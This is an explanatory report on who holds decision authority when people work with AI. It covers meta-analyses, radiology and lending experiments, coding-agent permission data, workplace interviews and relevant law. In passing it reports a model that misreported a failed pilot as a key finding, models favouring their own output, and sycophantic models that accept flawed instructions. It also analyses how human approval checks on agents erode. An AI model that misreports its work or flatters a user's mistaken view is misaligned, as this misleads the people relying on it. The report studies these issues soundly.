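There are only two possible answers, so the officer and the AI agree in 62 cases and disagree in 38. If she always followed the AI, she would be right in 24 of the 38, for a total of 80. A total of 76 means she chose correctly in only 20 of them, hardly better than tossing a coin. If she always knew which to believe, the pair would get 94 cases right. So combining the two could help a lot, but only if the officer can tell when the AI is wrong.

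If a law or the bank's own policy requires a human to decide, augmentation is the relevant measure, and the bank should give the officer the AI because accuracy rises from 70% to 76%. If the bank can choose who decides, it should also compare the pair with the AI alone. Over 10,000 applications, the four-point gap means the pair makes 400 more wrong decisions than the AI alone. The bank may still want a human to decide, for instance so that the baker can explain the roadworks to someone, but it should know how much accuracy it would lose.

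### Results across hundreds of experiments

Experiments measure performance in different units, such as accuracy, speed or quality scores. To combine their results, researchers often use Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much results vary), with a correction for small samples. By convention, a g of about 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

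Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, the pair did better than the human alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

Human-AI pairs did worse than the better of the two working alone when people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27), but did better when people created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). The gain on creation tasks could be due to chance, as there were only 34 effect sizes, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant.

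The relative strength of the human and the AI mattered even more. The pair beat both the human and the AI alone when the human was the better of the two (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One experiment in the analysis used the same interface for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time in each. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the pair 69%. In classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI's answer.

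Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI, so the pattern may differ for generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI only, using almost none of the same studies.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Pair compared with the human alone | g = 0.64 | g = 0.53, from 1,955 effect sizes |
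| Pair compared with the better party | g = −0.23 | g = −0.35, from 171 effect sizes |

The pattern is still there, but there isn't good evidence that the shortfall has grown. The 95% confidence intervals for the two estimates overlap considerably (−0.39 to −0.07 and −0.52 to −0.18), and leaving out experiments with unusual results shrinks the newer estimate to −0.20.

Only 54 of the roughly 450 newer experiments also tested the AI alone. The rest can show whether AI helps people, but not whether people working with the AI do better than the AI alone, so an organisation can't use most of this research to work out who should hold the decision.

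The 2026 analysis differs from the 2024 one in some details. In the 2024 analysis, explaining the AI's output made no significant difference, but in 2026 Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains over the human alone when the AI gave an explanation. Pairs also did better on both measures when the human and the AI divided the work, for example by handling different sub-tasks. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 analysis had assigned sub-tasks in advance. When the human was stronger than the AI, pairs in the 2026 analysis did not beat the human alone by a wide margin, which makes the earlier result about skilled people seem less secure.

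These comparisons are exploratory. The researchers examined many features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways too. The pooled estimate of the gain over humans working alone may also be somewhat too high, because smaller experiments reported larger effects.

AI agents did nearly all the work of the 2026 analysis, including finding the papers and extracting the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, and an agent built on a different company's model checked further samples. That agent agreed with 90% of the decisions on which abstracts to keep, and found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish, so most of the experiments probably used weaker models than the best of late 2026. Stronger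 models would raise the standard that a human-AI pair has to beat.

### Why a more accurate AI did not help radiologists

A large experiment in radiology helps to explain how people can fail to gain from a good AI. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 professional radiologists through companies that provide diagnosis at a distance. The radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients under four conditions:

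| | Without the AI's predictions | With the AI's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Without clinical history | X-ray only | X-ray and predictions |
| With clinical history | X-ray and history | X-ray, history and predictions |

The AI predicted the probability that the patient had various chest conditions. It had been trained on about 250,000 X-rays but could not use the clinical history, which included the treating doctor's reasons for the scan and the patient's vital signs and laboratory results.

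Each radiologist worked under all four conditions in random order. In one version, they read every patient's X-ray four times, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. In another, they judged each case first without the AI and then with it. No definitive test exists for most of the medical conditions they were assessing, so the researchers measured accuracy against the combined assessments of five experienced specialists.

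The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing the clinical history improved the radiologists' accuracy on average, but seeing the AI's predictions did not, even though they moved their own estimates towards those predictions. The radiologists became more accurate when the AI's predictions were made with high confidence and less accurate when the predictions were uncertain. The predictions also improved accuracy when the radiologists were unsure and reduced it when the radiologists were confident.

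Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two errors. The first is automation neglect, which means giving the AI's prediction too little weight. Alone, this wastes some of the AI's benefit but cannot make decisions worse. The second error, which can make decisions worse, is that the radiologists treated the AI's prediction as separate evidence, although both they and the AI had looked at the same X-ray.

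A made-up case shows how this second error leads to a wrong decision. Suppose that 10% of patients have a certain disease, so the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a faint shadow that is twice as common in patients with the disease as in those without it. This doubles the odds to 2 to 9, a probability of about 18%. If missing the disease is four times as bad as a false alarm, she should diagnose it only when the odds are above 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, so she doesn't diagnose it.

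The AI then flags the patient because of the same shadow. This adds no new evidence, so she should stay at 18%. If she counts the shadow again as separate evidence, the odds double to 4 to 9, or about 31%, and she makes the diagnosis. Even if she gives the flag only half the weight of separate evidence, multiplying the odds by the square root of 2 instead of by 2, she reaches about 24% and still makes the diagnosis.

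This explanation differs from the theory that people make less effort because they expect the AI to do the work. A radiologist could study every image as carefully as before and still combine the evidence badly. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) provides some support for the first error. People in this experiment received a plain recommendation instead of a probability, and they too gave the AI too little weight.

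### Dividing the cases instead of sharing each one

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should diagnose each patient, allowing for both accuracy and the cost of radiologists' time. Their rule used the AI's prediction to assign each case to the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist who could see the prediction, and most cases went to one of the first two. A hospital might, for example, let the AI decide when it is very confident and send other cases to radiologists without showing them its prediction. The Danish department partly did this when it let software replace the first reader in low-risk breast scans.

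Under such a rule, a radiologist has full authority over some cases and none over others, while whoever writes the rule has authority over all of them. A hospital would also have to justify hiding information from the doctor who signs the diagnosis, even if the doctor does better without it.

The calculation depends on radiologists continuing to make the same errors. Agarwal and colleagues find that many more patients should go to a radiologist with AI if radiologists combined the evidence correctly, so training might change the answer. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a mathematical model. In the model, a human with AI always does better than the AI alone when people combine the evidence perfectly. But if they overlook the overlap between their information and the AI's, the AI alone does better once its capability passes a certain level.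 If the overlap is severe, that level is the human's own capability. As models improve, the case for sharing a decision therefore depends increasingly on how well people use the AI's output.

In *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025), the economist David Autor and the Google executive James Manyika blame the tool instead. They argue that its designers built it to read scans as a radiologist does, although it lacked access to much of the information radiologists use. Two doctors who disagree can discuss what one of them has overlooked, but a radiologist who disagreed with this tool could only choose between its estimate and her own, with no way of telling which to trust. Autor and Manyika say that the tool made diagnoses less accurate, but the sentence they quote from an earlier version of the experiment supports only the claim that average performance did not improve.

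Their explanation fits the two errors, since a radiologist who knew that the AI was reacting to the faint shadow would be less likely to count it twice. It also fits the larger gains with AI explanations in the 2026 meta-analysis. But the experiment didn't test a tool designed for discussion, so it can't show that one would have worked. The AI also dates from 2019, and a current model could at least answer a radiologist's questions about an image.

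### How often reviewers catch errors

The human-in-the-loop model depends on reviewers noticing when the AI is wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians deciding how to treat acute respiratory failure. The study randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see the AI's inaccurate predictions and 134 to a system that withheld them. The second system used selective prediction, which means withholding predictions that are likely to be wrong.

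Clinicians who saw the wrong predictions chose the right treatment in 55% of cases. This was worse than clinicians did without AI, which suggests that they relied too much on the predictions. When the system withheld the wrong predictions, accuracy was 62%, but the difference from 55% was not statistically significant. Withholding predictions also led clinicians to miss more patients who needed treatment, though only among clinicians who had not used AI before.

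The 55% is not quite a detection rate, because a clinician can choose the right treatment without noticing that the AI was wrong. Wrong predictions were also common in the experiment. They might be rare in a bank, and if Bainbridge's argument about monitoring applies, reviewers there would then be less alert.

Reviewers also change correct answers, so knowing what share of errors they catch is not enough to tell whether review is worthwhile. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. Reviewers correct 55 of these but wrongly change 45 of the 900 correct decisions, or 5%. That leaves 90 errors, only ten fewer than with no review. If they wrongly changed 7%, there would be 108 errors, and the bank would do better without them. This is consistent with Lu's lending experiment, in which frequent disagreement with an accurate algorithm made decisions worse.

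An organisation that wants to know whether its checkpoint works should therefore count both kinds of change, and not just the number of overrides.

### When the manager is wrong

In these experiments, the human checks the AI's output. In practice, a manager also writes the request, and the request may contain the mistake. A model that goes along with a user's mistaken view instead of correcting it is called sycophantic. For example, if a manager asks for a plan to reach a mathematically impossible sales target, a sycophantic model writes the plan without pointing out that the target is impossible.

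*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek 3.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet on 30 business scenarios, ranging from daily operations to long-term strategy. Each scenario contained several deliberate ambiguities. One asked for a "highly effective" plan to review "all new and underperforming channels" without saying what would count as effective or whether a channel had to be both new and underperforming.

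A model first had to find the ambiguities in a task and ask a person about them before giving its advice. The person's answers improved the advice at every level of management, with the largest gain in how well it kept to the stated constraints. In tests with deliberately flawed instructions, some models challenged the instructions and others tended to comply.

The experiment tested AI models, not managers, so it does not show whether a manager would accept being challenged. Another AI model marked the answers, although people checked that its marking was sound. The four models tested are no longer the newest, and a company would need to test the one it uses.

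Even so, the results raise a problem for human checkpoints. If a model's answer matches the manager's view because the manager stated that view in the request, the match is not independent evidence. A manager who treats it as such counts the same opinion twice, and someone reviewing the plan later may do the same. A reviewer who did not write the request would be a better check, and a second request that leaves out the manager's view might be too.

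The clarifying questions also affect who shapes the decision. A manager who is asked what "effective" means has to choose between, say, more sales and lower costs. Without that question, the choice is in effect left to the model, and the manager may approve the plan without realising there was a choice.

### Store managers who drifted apart

In a single session, participants have little time to change how they work with an AI. A longitudinal study tracked 875 store managers' willingness to delegate tasks to an AI system over time. The researchers could not observe willingness directly, so they used a hidden Markov model, which assumes that each person is in one of several hidden states, such as high or low willingness, and that this state affects their behaviour. The model uses each manager's recorded choices to estimate which state the manager was probably in and how likely people are to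 move between states.

The managers may have been splitting into two groups. Those who recognised the AI's capability were very willing to delegate and worked with it more over time, while others tended to reduce its role. The researchers describe a feedback loop in which managers keep judging how well the AI performs, their judgment affects how willing they are to delegate, and that willingness affects how they judge the AI.

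Such a loop could lead people to form different opinions of the same AI. Suppose two managers let an AI order stock, and in the first month it orders too much milk for one of them. That manager goes back to ordering by hand and sees little of the AI's later work, so the bad month continues to weigh heavily in their judgment. The other manager sees 11 more months of good orders. By the end of the year they disagree about the system, each based on their own experience.

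Managers who were more willing to delegate tended to perform better, but this does not prove that delegating improved their results. Better managers may be quicker to see what an AI is good at, or the AI may work better in some stores than in others. Either would explain both the delegation and the results. To separate these explanations, a company could have the AI take over certain tasks for a few months in randomly chosen stores.

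Field data like these are relevant to the co-production model in a way that a one-off trial is not, because negotiation takes place over repeated rounds, and an experimenter who fixes the roles for an hour removes most of those rounds. A trial can show that people give an AI too little weight in a single session, but not whether they would still do so after six months of seeing its results.

However, the study supports only part of the model. It shows individual managers adjusting to an AI, which could happen without any negotiation among people. To find out whether managers copied their colleagues or gave in to pressure from head office, researchers would need to have records of those interactions or observe them directly, as the fieldworkers did at Weave.

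### Where current models miss an employer's standard

An AI model that outperforms an experiment's participants may still not produce work that an employer would accept. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, tested models on its own work. In a first round, six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

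Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. A task is ready to automate only when a model meets all of them. If a report has 20 requirements and the model meets 13, someone still has to find and fix the seven failures without knowing in advance where they are.

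Some of the failures would be easy for a hurried reviewer to miss. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the length limit for other models' answers too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. In a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still made a cluttered chart.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the test in November with six newer models. None met the employee standard, including the two that led Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. Those two were roughly level on the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65% on the real tasks, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. A company that chose between them by benchmark scores would have missed this difference. Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which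 is a reason not to let a model be the only judge of its own work.

These tasks come from one research group, and other employers may ask for less or for something different. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* covers a wider range of work, including architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compared AI agents' work on freelance projects with that of paid professionals. Claude Fable 5, an earlier model than those in Epoch's test, did at least as well as the professional on 15.8% of projects. The best agent when the benchmark was released did so on 2.5%.

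Some work is already shifting from people to AI. Hong and colleagues removed basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. People handed over the task after the AI had met a standard they had set, and they kept the authority to decide what an acceptable chart is.

### What the experimenter has already decided

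In more than 95% of the human-AI systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, the AI gave input and a human made the final decision. The experiments therefore mostly test the AI-assistance model. They provide much less evidence about processes that go ahead unless someone stops them, and very little about arrangements in which the people involved can change who decides.

The experimenter also usually decides what counts as the correct answer. This works well for identifying birds and fake reviews, where there is a fact to discover. It is harder in radiology, where the standard was the combined opinion of five specialists. At Weave, finance and the store managers disagreed about what made a good rota, so an experimenter would have had to take a side before measuring anyone's accuracy.

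Participants also lack some of the reasons that people at work have for accepting or rejecting an AI's advice. They don't have to explain to a manager why they overrode the AI, or worry that it will replace them if they help to improve it. In the 2026 meta-analysis, crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay and take part in many experiments, gained less from AI than other participants, so their results may be a poor guide to how much an experienced loan officer would gain.

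An experiment on co-production would have to let the participants decide some of these matters themselves. A bank could let half of its branches, chosen at random, set their own cut-offs and rules for overriding the system for a year, while head office set them for the rest. It could then compare defaults and complaints between the two groups, and see how much the branches had come to differ in who actually made the decisions. The bank's managers would still have to agree on how many extra defaults they would accept to keep businesses like the bakery open.

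## What interviews, surveys and usage records show about delegating to AI agents

In most experiments on human-AI decisions, the AI gives one piece of advice and a person makes one choice, but an AI agent can take dozens of steps before anyone makes a decision. At the bank, for example, the loan officer might see only the agent's finished draft of an offer to lend the baker €25,000. Researchers study this kind of delegation by interviewing workers, surveying people about what they would hand over, and counting what users do in the software. Most of the counts come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell agents and also use them heavily.

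### Assistant, arbiter and manager

*From Tool to Agent* reports interviews with 16 workers in the United States: six in healthcare, five in finance and five in a group the paper calls management, which includes two crew members at chain outlets. Each participant talked to an interviewer at work for about an hour and a half and demonstrated the system they used. The researchers found AI in three roles.

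| Role of the AI | Where they found it | Who or what decides | What workers need an explanation for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Healthcare | The clinician | To check the output against their own judgment |
| Arbiter | Finance | The system | To tell a customer why, and what to change |
| Manager | Management | The system directs the work, or its recommendation is the default | To challenge how it treats people over time |

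The doctors made the final decision, so they mainly wanted help checking the software. One radiologist wanted a warning when a result might be unreliable because the scan quality was poor or the data was unlike the training data.

Bank staff had much less control. They told customers whether an underwriting system had approved or refused them, usually without knowing why. One loan officer described two friends in very similar situations. The system approved one and refused the other, and the officer could only apologise. Two branch managers recalled bankruptcies that followed a natural disaster or a medical-insurance problem, where they thought the system had missed the context. They had few ways to add that context or change the result.

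The researchers call this an "accountability-authority asymmetry": workers remain accountable for outcomes even when authority over those outcomes has moved partly or fully to the AI. They count having to explain a decision as accountability, which is broader than Bovens's definition. The study's examples are mostly of staff explaining and apologising rather than employers disciplining them.

When AI acted as a manager, workers could often still choose, but disagreeing took more effort. A recruiting director said that once the recommendation appeared, choosing something else felt like "the decision that needs defending". A crew member at a chain said staff followed the scheduling system for a while after someone came to check, then went back to doing what they preferred. The system's authority there seems to have depended on the inspections. The crew member also wondered why one colleague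 was always at the bar, which no single day's schedule could explain.

The effect of the role itself is hard to separate from the effect of the work, because each role occurred mainly in one line of work. Bank staff may need explanations for customers because an arbiter makes the decision, or simply because they serve customers. The researchers acknowledge this problem. They also did not interview the people who chose or designed the systems, so "the AI decides" describes how branch staff see the decision, although somebody at the bank chose the system and its rules.

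The researchers also use the word "agentic" loosely. Participants used diagnostic, underwriting and scheduling software, which the researchers call agents because of its effect on work, however autonomous it is technically. The study is therefore better evidence about accountability than about agents that plan long tasks. Such agents would probably make the bank worker's problem worse, since she would have to explain a series of actions instead of one refusal.

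### Managers who choose what to delegate

The gap should be smaller when the same person delegates the work and answers for the result. Schatz and Blaschke (2026), in *Manager-AI Agency Dyads in Skilled Crafts*, studied managers at 16 small and medium-sized craft firms in Germany who used generative AI. They found three arrangements, which they call execution, sparring and representation: managers used AI to carry out tasks, to extend their own reasoning, and to handle more communication than they otherwise could, respectively. Different factors prompted managers to delegate in each arrangement.

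A roofer, for instance, might have an AI turn measurements into a quotation (execution), argue with it about whether to hire an apprentice (sparring), and let it answer customers' messages (representation). Hiring is the most important decision, but the roofer still makes it. Representation may give away more authority than it seems to, because if the AI promises a customer that work will start on Tuesday, the roofer has to keep the promise or explain why it was broken.

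Unlike the bank staff, managers in the craft firms can stop using the AI, which makes these firms a useful contrast. However, the study covers one sector in one country, and managers may remember their choices as more deliberate than they were. The study also classifies what managers delegate, not how carefully they check it.

*Organizing Around AI* (Jha and Ansari, 2025) reports interviews with engineers and managers. Some used AI directly in their main work, where they could verify the output, while others used it for supporting tasks such as summarising, filling in templates and sorting requests. Oversight routines differed between the two uses. The research is still in progress, but it suggests that firms may check summaries less carefully because they seem peripheral. This is a risk because, as Hill argues, a summary can lose caveats that would have changed a decision.

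### Approving steps and approving plans

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask its user for permission by default before each action, which is a pure form of the human-in-the-loop model. Anthropic has published two reports on how people used it.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users by experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks something or is interrupted.)

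Anthropic concludes that experienced users have stopped checking every step and instead let the agent work, intervening when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but users who have turned off approvals can no longer object by refusing one, so they may interrupt more often without paying closer attention. People who found the agent unreliable may also have given up long before their 750th session.

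According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act but rejected 39% of the plans it proposed. About a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

The 97% figure could simply mean that most actions were harmless. To test this, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, a decline consistent with Bainbridge's work on automation.

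This experiment changed what was on the screen and recorded whether the decision changed, which an ordinary log of approvals would not show. The decision usually stayed the same. The testers had the formal power to stop each action, but most had little real control over the action that mattered.

Anthropic also ran an automated check on the commands, which blocked 937 of them, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers blocked only six that the check had allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, hardly more than the check alone.

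These numbers may not hold outside the test environment, since an engineer whose own database was at risk might have read the request properly. Anthropic also had an interest in the comparison, because it published the results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The fall in attention during a session is harder to dismiss, since the testers had no more at stake at the start than at the end.

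The two reports are compatible if people supervise the direction of the work but not its individual steps. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests this, and so does Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. The more expertise someone had in the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction.

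However, decisions about "how" can be important. Suppose an engineer at the bank asks an agent to add severance payments to the rating system. The agent has to choose how the system handles a blank field, and treats it as zero income. That execution decision could lead to the same kind of refusal as the German pensioner's. The agent also influences planning, because it selects the options the user sees. In the February report, the most common reason Claude Code stopped was to offer the user a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35% of its stops.

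From 14 August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, though users who had already chosen another setting could keep it. Enterprise customers had to switch it on themselves at first. This looks like the loop in the co-production model. Users got into the habit of clicking "approve", their clicks became evidence, and the company then changed who or what approves an action. But a supplier made this change on behalf of many organisations, and most of their staff had no part in any negotiation.

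Some users decide for themselves when to check an agent's work. In Anthropic's customer story *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer called Kai describes running three or four sessions at once and checking on them when necessary. But when the agent reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he goes back to approving each action. Kai seems to keep closer control when he would have to answer to other people for a mistake.

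### Tasks completed and decisions made

In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), more than half of the research tasks that agents completed successfully, among those that would take a person four to eight hours, involved at least one human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises later estimates from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). In October, agents completed an estimated 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without human intervention, up from 13% in March. For tasks of two to four hours, the share rose from 23% to 46%.

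The September and November figures measure different things. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks, complete 35 alone and 40 with help, and fail at 25. They completed 35% of the tasks without intervention, but more than half of their 75 successes needed a person. OpenAI also updated its method for the November comparison and warned that researchers may have changed what they delegated to agents, so the increase does not measure capability alone.

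"Without intervention" means that nobody steered the agent between the request and the result. A researcher still chose the task and could throw away the output. The figures therefore show that people gave up control over the intermediate steps more often, but not that they gave up the decision about what to do with the result. These two kinds of control are harder to separate when the task is monitoring training runs for problems. If researchers stop watching a run because an agent is watching it, the agent in effect decides which problems they hear about. Agents succeeded unaided at 79% of these monitoring tasks, against 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs models for users.

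OpenAI says its people still set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. It also reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what agents write, measured in tokens (small pieces of text). That share is weak evidence that people still make the important decisions, because such decisions can be short. If an agent writes 200 words advising a team to drop a project and 20,000 words of code for another one, planning is about 1% of its output, but the advice could matter more than the code.

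Usage records from academic scientists suggest that AI takes part in setting research directions. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Scientists exploring directions often asked the AI to propose what to investigate. When developing a specific question, they usually supplied it themselves and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. On average, they followed up on about a third of requests, for instance by asking for a check or revision. The lack of a follow-up doesn't show that a scientist accepted an answer unchecked, since they could have ignored it or tested it in the laboratory. Liao, Shan and Chatterji all have ties to OpenAI.

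Counts of code are even less direct evidence of who makes decisions, because they don't show who chose what to build. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) points out that this does not mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job, but estimates that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. Some of Kwa's colleagues at the research organisation METR disagree. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reports that Claude now writes 90% of its own code, a figure from Anthropic's filing to sell shares.

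Interviews, surveys and usage records show where people may be losing control. According to The Decoder, human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Suppose an engineer used to review 400 lines a day in 80 minutes, or 12 seconds a line. With eight times as much code and the same 80 minutes, the engineer would have 1.5 seconds a line. The engineer would still have the right to reject code, but much less chance of finding a reason to. A company can avoid this by letting code wait, hiring reviewers or having software do some of the checking, and each choice puts authority in a slightly different place.

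Other figures from the two companies vary in what they imply about authority:

| Figure | What it counts | What it implies about authority |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, produced 99.8% of the weekly tokens in June 2026 | Text from AI tools inside OpenAI | Nothing, because it compares Codex with other AI tools and not with people |
| Agents worked 3.1 days for each day of human work in OpenAI's research organisation in August 2026 | Running time | Staff can't have watched most of the work as it happened |
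| Interventions per session by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 in late 2025 | How often people stepped in | Staff steered less, perhaps because success on their hardest tasks doubled |

The first row comes from OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), which also reports that over a quarter of what staff in business functions did with Codex was engineering or coding. A finance employee who can build a tool no longer has to ask the engineers for it, so the engineers may lose the authority to decide whether it gets built.

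Anthropic has also tested whether a model could choose the direction of research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment on difficult points in real research sessions, where a researcher had to choose the next step. Claude "matched the human's judgment" 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The article also says the experiment tested whether Claude could pick a better step than the researcher, so it is unclear whether the percentages measure agreement or quality. The researchers made the actual choices in those sessions, so the percentages only concern what Claude could decide.

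### When a team can't tell who decided

Usage records normally link an agent to one user. In a team, it can be hard to tell afterwards whose judgment went into a piece of work. Imteyaz, Rifat and colleagues (2026) call this "contribution dissolution" in *Nobody Did This*. A worker may have written the prompt, reviewed the answer and accepted it, but still be unable to defend the argument or say which parts were their own. If an agent merges two colleagues' positions into one document, the rest of the team can't see whose position prevailed.

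Imteyaz and colleagues argue that better records will not make people accountable for work they do with AI agents. A log can show that an agent rewrote a paragraph at 10:42, but not whether the main idea came from the person or the agent, or whether the person would defend that idea if challenged. They think people become accountable when colleagues see them make a judgment and can question it at the time.

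This is a proposal for a workshop and has no data of its own. In one planned exercise, participants would receive a report, its drafts and a log of every agent interaction, and try to establish who had the central idea. The organisers planned to construct these materials themselves and said in advance that the log would give no definitive answer, so the exercise could illustrate their argument but hardly test it. The argument also applies better to tracing the origin of an idea than to assigning responsibility for a decision. The bank may never find out who first thought of offering the baker €25,000, but it can still make one officer answerable for the offer, and a log can show that she approved it.

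In *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI*, Sankaran and Banerjee (2026) gave three teams of four researchers 100 minutes to produce a research paper with AI tools. A silent observer watched each team, and together the observers logged 33 interactions with AI. Teams accepted one output unchanged and modified five, and the observers recorded no decision for the other 27.

Sankaran and Banerjee warn that the missing records do not prove the teams skipped evaluation. People may have decided privately, or the observers may have been too busy to write it down. But the teams complained that they couldn't keep up, and two said in almost the same words that they had "plowed ahead" instead of checking quality. One team found a summary from Claude, which was full of unexplained acronyms, hard to understand. Another stopped using AI to design its experiment, a clear decision about authority that the group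 made during the work.

The pilot can't show that AI caused the problem, because it had no teams without AI and a 100-minute deadline would make almost anyone skip checks. But it does show how team members can lose their say in a decision without handing it to anyone. If four people each work privately with an AI and one of them combines the results, that person may settle several disagreements the others never knew they had.

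### What surveys can establish

Surveys can cover many more occupations than interviews, but their questions often don't measure decision authority separately. A 2025 survey by Shao and colleagues, described in *From Tool to Agent*, asked workers how much human involvement they wanted, on a five-level scale from full automation to essential human control. It covered 844 tasks in 104 occupations, and preferences varied across tasks and workers. In separate workshops, 54 knowledge workers from seven industries mostly expected generative AI to do menial work under human review.

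People can be involved in a task without having authority over it. The Danish radiographers spent time on every knee X-ray but had no mandate to question the diagnosis. A manager who can veto an agent's plan might spend only ten seconds on it and still keep full control. A worker who asks for an "equal partnership" with AI could therefore mean sharing the labour or sharing the final say. Workers' preferences also reveal little about what an employer will allow. The bank staff already knew they wanted to add a customer's circumstances to a case, but wanting this didn't mean the bank would let them.

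Employers are no easier to survey on this point. A bank whose software sends refusals at 5 p.m. unless an officer stops them could honestly answer yes or no if asked whether it lets AI make decisions on its own. Better questions would be what happens when nobody responds and who can reverse the result.

OpenAI's November report included a hypothetical question, which EconoTimes also describes, about what researchers would give up to keep the most advanced coding agents. The median researcher would have given up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff. The respondents work for a company that sells such agents, and none of them had to make the sacrifice. Their answers still bear on authority, because a right to switch agents off is less useful when doing so would set a team back so much.

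Usage records give a rough idea of what organisations allow. In its February report, Anthropic estimated that 73% of the actions agents took through its developer interface had a human in the loop in some way, and that 0.8% were irreversible. Human involvement was less common on harder work, falling from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones. Claude classified each action on its own, so it could miss a person who reviewed the work later. It could also count many things as involvement. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can often undo mistakes, so the averages are weak evidence about banks or hospitals.

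### Why workers and usage records give different pictures

Claude Code users in Anthropic's records seem to have a lot of control. They write the request, reject many of the plans and choose how much to supervise. The bank staff and crew members interviewed had very little control. Part of the reason is that the records come from people who operate an agent, while many of the interviewed workers had to work under a system that someone else had chosen and configured. Usage records also leave out people who never use the software.

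Both kinds of evidence show that accepting an AI's proposal takes almost no effort, while rejecting it creates extra work or delay. The recruiting director had to justify any departure from the recommendation, and a programmer who refuses a command delays the work. A count of acceptances therefore overstates how much people agree with an AI, whoever chose the system.

Both accounts could be accurate for the same loan. Suppose an engineer uses a coding agent to build the bank's new underwriting system. The engineer rejects two plans, approves the third and tests the result, so the developer's records show a person in charge. A few months later, the system refuses the baker a loan, and the officer who has to tell her cannot find out why.

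## When the law counts a decision as human

Whether the baker can demand an explanation, and from whom, may depend on whether the law treats the decision to refuse her as a machine's or a person's. Legislators and judges have had to answer this question for real lenders and employers, and most have adopted rules that follow some version of the human-in-the-loop model of decision authority. They disagree about how much a person must do before a decision counts as human.

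| Rule | What it requires | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | No significant decision about a person by automated means alone, with exceptions | Has applied since May 2018 |
| Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act | Trained overseers who can override or stop a high-risk system | Adopted, but covers credit and hiring systems only from 2 December 2027 |
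| California's rules on automated decision-making | Notice, access and opt-out rights, unless a human is sufficiently involved | Final, with compliance due by 1 January 2027 |
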